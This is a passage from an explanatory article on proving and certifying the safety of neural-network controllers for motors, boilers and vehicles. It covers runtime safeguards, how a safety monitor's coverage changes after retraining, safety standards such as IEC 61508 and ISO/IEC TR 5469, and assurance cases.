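3. It checked that this current would be at most 13 A and that the available voltage could hold it steady.
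4. If either check failed, it replaced the command with a safe one.

Schenke built two versions. In one, the network chose among the switching states of the inverter, the electronics that supply the motor, and the safeguard checked each state. In the other, the network set a continuous voltage, and the safeguard solved a small optimisation problem to find the nearest safe voltage. Noise or an inaccurate model could mean that no command passed the checks. In that case, the switching version chose the state with the lowest predicted current, and the continuous version allowed the smallest possible violation.

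Schenke first tested both safeguards with random commands and then trained ten controllers with each version, for ten minutes per controller. The emergency shutdown never triggered, although the current sometimes went slightly over 13 A. In a high-speed test of the continuous version, the motor had enough voltage 99.994 per cent of the time, according to the identified model. At 10,000 control steps a second, the remaining 0.006 per cent is about one step every 1.7 seconds.

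The safeguard's predictions were usually accurate, but the worst errors used up much of the 3 A margin between the two limits. In the switching version, average errors were about 0.4 A or less, but the error in one component of the current reached 2.5 A. In the continuous version, the average was about 0.04 A and the maximum 1.8 A. Schenke also warns that heavily loaded motors might change their behaviour faster than the model can follow. The results are therefore good experimental evidence for this motor, but not a proof of safety.

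The safeguard was active in all the training runs, so they don't show how many shutdowns it prevented or how much it reduced performance. The only measurable effect on performance came from the continuous safeguard, which needed so much computing that Schenke doubled the time between control steps from 50 to 100 microseconds. Even then, the slowest measured step took 90 microseconds.

Both versions followed the requested torque, with response times of about 5 milliseconds for the switching version and 2.2 for the continuous one. But they also wasted energy by drawing current that contributed nothing to the torque. Schenke accepts that the controllers still perform worse than conventional model-based ones but doesn't measure the difference. He considers several explanations for the wasted current, such as too little training and vibrations in the test bench, and none of them involve the safeguard.

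Training also made the controllers less dependent on the safeguard. When the safeguard overruled a command, the training program recorded the original command with a low reward, so the network could learn from the mistake without the command reaching the motor. In the switching version, the safeguard intervened much less often towards the end of training.

### A monitor's coverage depends on the controller

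Calculations like the one for 3.4 boiler-years assume that the filter catches the same share of dangerous events after the network changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested this assumption with a simulated car in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. A network drove the car, and a separate monitor detected obstacles with a laser scanner and triggered emergency braking. They saved the network at five stages of training and ran each version through 2,400 scenarios with different routes and traffic.

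Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed the recorded run and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before the crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented. The table gives the results with twice the usual number of other vehicles.

| Version | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage (%) | Crashes per km with monitor |
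|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 71 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 75 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 71 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 73 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 60 | 0.20 |

Version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18 per cent more often with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations the monitor could handle, and a larger share of those that remained were too difficult for it. An assessor who applied the coverage measured for version 2 to version 5 would have underestimated the crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

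All five networks were immature and crashed about once every one to three kilometres, so the percentages are weak evidence about real cars. The set-up also favoured the monitor, because the monitor could not cause accidents, for example by braking unnecessarily in front of another vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues present the result only as proof that the effect can occur. They conclude that assessors need to evaluate the network and the monitor together after every change to the network.

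A proven limit avoids part of this problem. The boiler with c = 0.3 is safe with any network, so retraining can't reduce the limiter's coverage as long as the plant behaves like the model. The monitor in the car had no such proof, and its coverage was an average over the crashes each network caused.

However, safety depends on the network again if the model is wrong. If the true growth factor of the boiler is 1.25 instead of 1.2, the baseline alone brings a deviation of 1 down to 0.75, and a correction of 0.3 then raises it to 1.05. A network that always adds 0.3 will therefore push the water past the limit, although one that keeps the water near its target will never reach that state. Engineers don't have to repeat the proof after retraining, but they still have to test the whole system and check how often the limiter intervenes.

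## How standards and certification bodies weigh tests and proofs

A manufacturer with good test results, a proof and a runtime limit still has to convince an assessor that together they are enough. The assessor usually works for an independent certification body, because IEC writes standards but doesn't attest that any product meets them. IEC 61508 gives assessors long tables of techniques, graded by safety integrity level (SIL), but its committee had hand-written programs in mind. Newer documents deal with learned components directly, but most are non-binding guidance.

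### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The table of design techniques in the software part of IEC 61508 (2010 edition) has a row on artificial intelligence. The entry is neutral at SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), but from SIL 2 upwards the standard does not recommend the technique. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) explains that this is because AI may make it harder to show that the software meets its specification, has no design faults, behaves predictably and is simple enough to understand and test.

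This row's full title is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", so it concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system and doesn't literally cover a network that sets a burner. Many writers still take it as a general verdict on neural networks. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) concludes from it that the standard can't be used to verify them. The reasons behind the row do apply to a burner controller, because an assessor who distrusts a network that corrects occasional faults is unlikely to trust one that runs the whole boiler.

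"Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique if they justify the choice to the assessor. Some other standards explicitly forbid AI, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* lists the nuclear standard IEC 60880 and the avionics standard DO-178C among those that ban it at high integrity levels. It also interprets the automotive standard ISO 26262 as permitting AI, because that standard never mentions it. This is of little help to a car maker, since ISO 26262 provides no method for showing that a network is good enough.

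IEC 61508 includes both probabilistic testing and formal methods in its tables, and Zhang and Li note that it highly recommends formal methods for systems with a high SIL. A developer who followed only its advice about code could end up with strong evidence about the program but almost none about the weights.

### Measures written for code

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition of TR 5469. One of its annexes assesses how well each technique in IEC 61508's software part fits AI. The annex separates the trained model from the parts that are the same in every application, such as the matrix multiplication library.

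| Technique in IEC 61508 | Judgement in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic testing | Applicable, with a target probability and a systematically specified test set |
| Equivalence classes and boundary values | Applicable |
| Coding standards | Applicable to libraries, very difficult for the model |
| Full structural coverage, including MC/DC | Applicable to libraries and the model's code, but less informative than for ordinary programs |
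| Limits on module size | Count nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Formal proof | Possible to some extent, but hardly for a whole AI application |
| Stateless design | Not appropriate |

A test technique can be "applicable" without being effective. The spiked boiler controller passed its equivalence-class and boundary tests, and TR 5469 warns elsewhere that many established test techniques may be inefficient or "not effective at all" for most data-driven AI.

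TR 5469's judgement on formal proof is too pessimistic for small controllers. Its reason, the size of the executable code, is fair for the complete program. But verifiers settled all 186 standard properties of the ACAS Xu networks in the 2026 competition, and those proofs cover the whole network, though not the code that runs it. The entry on stateless design is also odd, because a feed-forward network such as the boiler controller keeps no memory between readings and is therefore already stateless.

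In a 2024 technical specification on formal methods, IEC warns that even ordinary software can fail while running after developers have followed the techniques recommended in the tables. IEC instead introduces "assurance points", each consisting of two items, such as a specification and a program, and a mathematically provable property of the two. For the boiler, the items would be the control envelope and the network's weights, and the property would be that every command stays within the envelope. IEC wrote the specification for conventional software, but assurance points are easier to apply to networks than a coding standard is.

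### Usage levels and technology classes

TR 5469 classifies each use of AI by its role in the safety function. The examples in the last column apply the levels to a boiler.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Boiler example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically | The network runs the burner and nothing else prevents overheating |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but can't make such decisions | The network checks the cut-out's sensor for faults |
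| B1 and B2 | Helps only during development | The network proposes constants for a PID controller |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly | The network runs the burner and a separate cut-out prevents overheating |
| D | Can't affect a safety function | The network forecasts energy costs on an isolated computer |

Level C is easy to underestimate. TR 5469 gives the example of AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose the cut-out fails on one demand in 1,000. If the network triggers it once a year, the boiler overheats once in 1,000 years on average. If a retrained network triggers it ten times a day, the boiler overheats more than three times a year, even though the cut-out is unchanged.

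The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I. For Class II, developers can make up for what the standards lack with additional methods. No suitable set of methods is yet known for Class III, and the report offers no way to use such technology at any level except D. Deep learning models probably belong to Class II or III, while the libraries they run on can belong to Class I.

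A network's class depends partly on what engineers can find out about it. Under TR 5469, they can treat a network as Class I if they can analyse and verify its trained parameters. The spiked controller would qualify because it consists of four straight lines that an assessor can check by hand, although the assessor would then reject it. A network with a million weights would not qualify, but a proof of its main safety property might help move it from Class III to Class II.

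For Class II, the table in TR 5469 calls for an "appropriate set of requirements". The report gives examples but doesn't specify a fixed set, so an assessor can't look up how many failure-free tests a level A1 controller needs, or whether a proof can replace some of them. The report does specify that at levels A1 to C, a controller has to stop learning before the system goes into service.

### What the newer documents count as evidence

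The most specific advice in TR 5469 concerns test data. It sets out four questions:

1. Do the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis?
2. For each risk, do they cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause it?
3. Are they large and diverse enough to cover the possible states of the trained system completely?
4. Do the results stay stable when inputs vary in ways that a person would consider unimportant?

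The suggested answers use several of the methods described above. Combinatorial testing can reveal missing variations, the required failure probability helps determine the number of tests, and a search for adversarial examples can test stability. However, no finite set of tests can cover a continuous range of states, so a developer would need a slope limit or a proof to answer yes to the third question with confidence.

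*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) explains how two documents supplement ISO 26262 for road vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that occur when nothing has broken. Developers look for "triggering conditions", situations that expose a weakness in the design, and show that the remaining risk meets acceptance criteria they have set. Corner cases fit the description of a triggering condition well. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on data sets, on properties such as robustness, on monitoring after release and on the argument that connects the evidence. It also emphasises that the safety goals must hold on the hardware that will run the network, so evidence about the original model is not enough.

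ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. Its first part divides assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical ones, and its second part, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Robustness usually means that small changes to an input don't change the output much. Proofs of robustness normally apply only to inputs close to particular ones, so they can leave most of the operational design domain uncovered.

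In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about the whole path from the data through training to the finished implementation. Its 2024 concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace had already studied formal methods for this purpose in a report published in 2023. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a bearing in aircraft equipment will last. They examined whether small changes in the readings could change the estimate too much, and whether signs of greater wear could ever lengthen it. The second property is like the requirement that hotter water must never lead to a higher burner command. The study supports using proofs in certification, but it provides little evidence about closed loops because a network that predicts maintenance doesn't control anything.

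### Drafts, guidance and law in 2026

An international standard or technical specification can contain requirements that an assessor checks one by one, while a technical report such as TR 5469 is only informative. None of these documents binds a manufacturer unless a law, a contract or a certification scheme refers to it.

| Document | Field | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | General | 2010 edition, with a third edition in preparation |
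| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | General | Technical report, 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | General | Ballot on the committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural networks | International standard, 2023 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | International standard, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | Publicly available specification, 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Aviation | Joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE |
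| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery | Law, applies from 20 January 2027 |

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the document most likely to change practice across industries. It is a series of technical specifications with the same title as TR 5469, and its third part contains examples of application. That part still needed another vote before publication when the April ballot closed. According to BSI, a joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series. Its scope includes AI inside the safety function and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled system.

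TR 5469 notes that IEC 61508's row on artificial intelligence and its row on dynamic reconfiguration, which could cover networks that keep changing their weights, are under review for future editions.

The EU Machinery Regulation is legally binding, but it mainly determines who assesses the product. Manufacturers of safety components with fully or partially "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning have to involve an independent body instead of assessing the product themselves. The term clearly fits a controller that keeps learning in service, but less obviously fits one whose weights were frozen before it left the factory. In either case, the regulation doesn't specify how many tests manufacturers must run or which properties they must prove.

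### A network that replaces a motor sensor

Scholz and colleagues, from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS, show what such evidence might look like for a small electric motor. A conventional controller runs the motor using the rotor's angle, which a network estimates from currents and voltages to save the cost of a sensor. A wrong estimate makes the controller apply current at the wrong moment, so the network affects the motor's motion even though it doesn't choose the commands.

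They first had to decide how large an error in the estimated angle the motor could tolerate. They added errors to the angle in simulation and required the motor's speed to stay within 2 per cent of its target, except for deviations lasting up to 10 milliseconds. They then set a limit of ±3 degrees on the angle error, which they describe as conservative. It isn't fully clear from the published results why they chose this limit. They report that constant errors between −10 and −5 degrees were acceptable at certain loads, but that range doesn't include the chosen limit.

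The robustness requirement is that, for every disturbance m in a stated set,

P(angle error ≤ 3° | m) ≥ 0.95

The set of disturbances includes current and voltage readings up to 5 per cent too high or too low, a constant offset, random noise, and readings that freeze or disappear for a few time steps. Scholz and colleagues took some of these ranges from the data sheets of typical current sensors and assumed the others. The network met the requirement for most of the disturbances, but offsets could bring it below 95 per cent even within the stated range.

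Some of the passes are weak evidence. For frozen and missing readings, the test altered only about 1 per cent of the data, so the network could have been wrong on every altered reading and still have passed if it was right on about 96 per cent of the rest. The 95 per cent figure also does not reflect when the errors occur. Isolated errors may do no harm because the motor's inertia smooths them out, but the same number of errors in a row could last longer than 10 milliseconds.

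The white paper is more convincing about the conversion to the target chip, a step that many studies skip. Scholz and colleagues allowed a total error of 1 degree for importing the model, rounding its weights, optimising it and generating the code. This corresponds to an error of about 0.017 in the network's outputs, which are the sine and cosine of the angle. The measured mean squared error was 0.0000029, so a typical error was about 0.0017, a tenth of the limit. More than 95 per cent of the errors were below 0.005. However, these figures come from sampled inputs and do not establish an upper bound, and the researchers assumed that the code generator introduced no error.

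Scholz and colleagues also tested four monitors meant to recognise unfamiliar inputs. At the largest offset, the best monitor flagged about 65 per cent of the readings and the worst about 5 per cent. None of them detected the frozen or missing readings. Scholz and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because the network copes with such faults, but that conclusion relies on the test that altered only 1 per cent of the data. They recommend adding other checks at system level.

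Infineon sells the microcontroller that the white paper recommends, so it has an interest in showing that such systems are feasible. The chip's certificate for the highest automotive integrity level covers the hardware but not the network. The white paper ends with a standard notice that customers may not use Infineon's products in life-endangering applications without written approval. The paper contains no proof about the network and no statistical limit on dangerous failures, so it is best read as an example of good development practice.

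### From a hazard to a formal property

The specialists who translate a hazard into a formal property also have to respond to the verifier's result. In Fink and colleagues' workflow, they revise the controller or the specification if the verifier finds a counterexample. If the proof succeeds, they deploy the controller and continue to monitor it.

| Specialist | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Safety engineer | Overheated water must not scald anyone or damage the boiler |
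| Control engineer | From any start between −1 and 1, the deviation x always stays in that range |
| Formal methods expert | For every x from −1 to 1, −1 ≤ 1.2x + f(x) ≤ 1, where f is the network |

The last line covers only one step, which is enough here because the next step starts in the same range. Fink and colleagues caution that engineers can't always simplify a requirement this way, for example when a command has delayed effects.

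A common objection is that a proof establishes only what its specification states. Suppose the network learns the rule f(x) = −0.2x. The next deviation is then 1.2x − 0.2x = x, so the property holds for every x and the proof succeeds. But water that starts at a deviation of −0.9 stays there forever. If that temperature is lukewarm, Legionella bacteria can grow in the tank and make people ill, a hazard the safety engineer left out of the specification.

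The objection applies to tests as well, because a tester who checks only the range from −1 to 1 would pass the same controller. But a person who looks at the temperature curve from a test may notice that the water never warms up, while a verifier usually reports only that the property holds. TR 5469 recommends physical tests partly because they can uncover hazards that the analysis missed. Engineers can also test the specification by giving the verifier several controllers that they know to be bad. If it accepts −0.2x, the specification is missing a requirement.

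Learned controllers often have no specification. TR 5469 points out that the training data take its place, so there are no separate statements that an assessor could trace to individual tests. Fink and colleagues hope for tools that would let safety and control engineers write formal properties without a specialist, as NASA's FRET does for other systems. Such tools could prevent errors in translating requirements into formal properties, but the engineers would still have to identify hazards such as bacteria themselves.

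### An assurance case for the boiler

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that rules linking each SIL to a list of measures can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes assurance cases instead, in which the developer argues that the measures chosen for a particular system are sufficient. ISO 26262 already requires a safety case for conventional cars, so this is not a radical change.

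KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation, describes how an assurance case is structured. The case starts with a claim, such as "the product is safe", and supports it with premises. Each premise then becomes a claim with its own premises, until every remaining claim has direct evidence. The developer must also state the assumptions behind each step.

In the boiler example, an ordinary formula supplies −0.5x and a network adds a correction v, which a limiter keeps within ±0.2. Disturbances w can shift the water by another 0.1 per step. The main claim is that the boiler doesn't overheat dangerously within its operational design domain. The amounts of evidence in this example are invented.

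| Claim | Evidence | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping x between −1 and 1 prevents overheating | Hazard analysis by experts | Judgement |
| The next deviation, 0.7x + v + w, stays between −1 and 1 | 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1 | Proof |
| v stays between −0.2 and 0.2 | Limiter after the network | Runtime limit |
| The program on the boiler's processor matches the formulas | Runs on the real hardware, including invalid network outputs | Test |
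| w exceeds ±0.1 on at most one day in 1,000 | 3,000 independent recorded days without an excess | Statistics |
| Plausible valve and sensor faults don't make w larger | Search in a detailed simulation that found every planted fault and no others | Search |
| The cut-out fails on at most one demand in 1,000 | 3,000 failure-free demands | Statistics |

Writing the argument out like this makes it clear that the proof, though certain, depends on a limit for w that has only statistical support. One excess in 1,000 days is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. If every excess led to overheating, the controller alone would miss even the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵. With the cut-out, the rate falls to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, below the SIL 3 limit of 10⁻⁷. This multiplication is valid only if the cut-out fails independently of whatever caused the excess. If the controller and the cut-out share a temperature sensor,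 a reading that is too low could disable both.

The search can't prove that w stays small. Its main use is to challenge the limit on w before a real boiler does.

KAN points out that software can check some assumptions during operation. The boiler's program can calculate w after every step by subtracting 0.7x + v from the new deviation. If w exceeds 0.1, the program can warn the owner and switch off the network's correction. The manufacturer can also collect these values from all its boilers and correct the argument if w exceeds 0.1 more often than expected.

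The limiter would keep the proof and the runtime limit valid after retraining. The engineers would still have to check the recordings, since a new network may keep the boiler in conditions that the old one avoided. Without a limiter, they would need a proof about the network's weights for the second and third rows.

The flexibility of assurance cases is also their main weakness. AMLAS, an established method for structuring such arguments for machine learning, does not define how safe is safe enough, as KAN notes, so two assessors could disagree about the same argument. The German research project ExamAI therefore proposed two separate arguments, one showing that the developer has reduced the risk as far as is practicable and the other showing with numbers that the remaining risk is low enough. The second is usually harder to make for a learned controller, but without it a long list of sensible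 measures could conceal an unacceptable failure rate.

### What certifiers have accepted so far

There seems to be no well-documented case of a certification body accepting a neural network as the controller in a high-integrity safety function. Railways provide the clearest evidence. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that railways do not use AI in functions that need the higher SILs. On the Copenhagen Metro, for example, the functions that keep trains apart and control their speed are at SIL 4, and door control is at SIL 3. Railways do use neural networks for less critical tasks, such as predicting when track equipment will need maintenance.

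*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* cites the gap between typical accuracy of 80 to 99 per cent and the permitted hazard rates as one reason. The comparison is a little unfair, because accuracy counts errors per decision and hazard rates count dangerous events per hour. A train that misreads one image in a hundred may correct itself on the next. Even allowing for this, the gap between 1 error in 100 and 1 dangerous failure in 100 million hours is enormous, and better test scores alone won't close it.

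Fink and colleagues note that IEC 61511, the process industry's functional safety standard, also doesn't consider neural networks for emergency shutdown systems. Operators can still use a network for ordinary control, like the one in CERN's cooling towers, if conventional equipment provides the protection.

Zhang and Li mention an "AI-powered" insulin pump, the MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2016. The pump adjusts a patient's insulin automatically, so a bad command could cause serious harm. But its control algorithm is a form of PID controller, not a neural network, so its approval is no evidence of how a regulator would treat learned weights.

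Certificates for parts of a learned system can also be misleading. Infineon's microcontroller has one, and TR 5469 describes TensorRT as certified. TensorRT is a program that converts trained networks to run efficiently. These certificates mean an assessor can rely on the chip or the conversion program to do its job, but the spiked controller would still command full heat at 0.301 if it ran on certified hardware with certified software.
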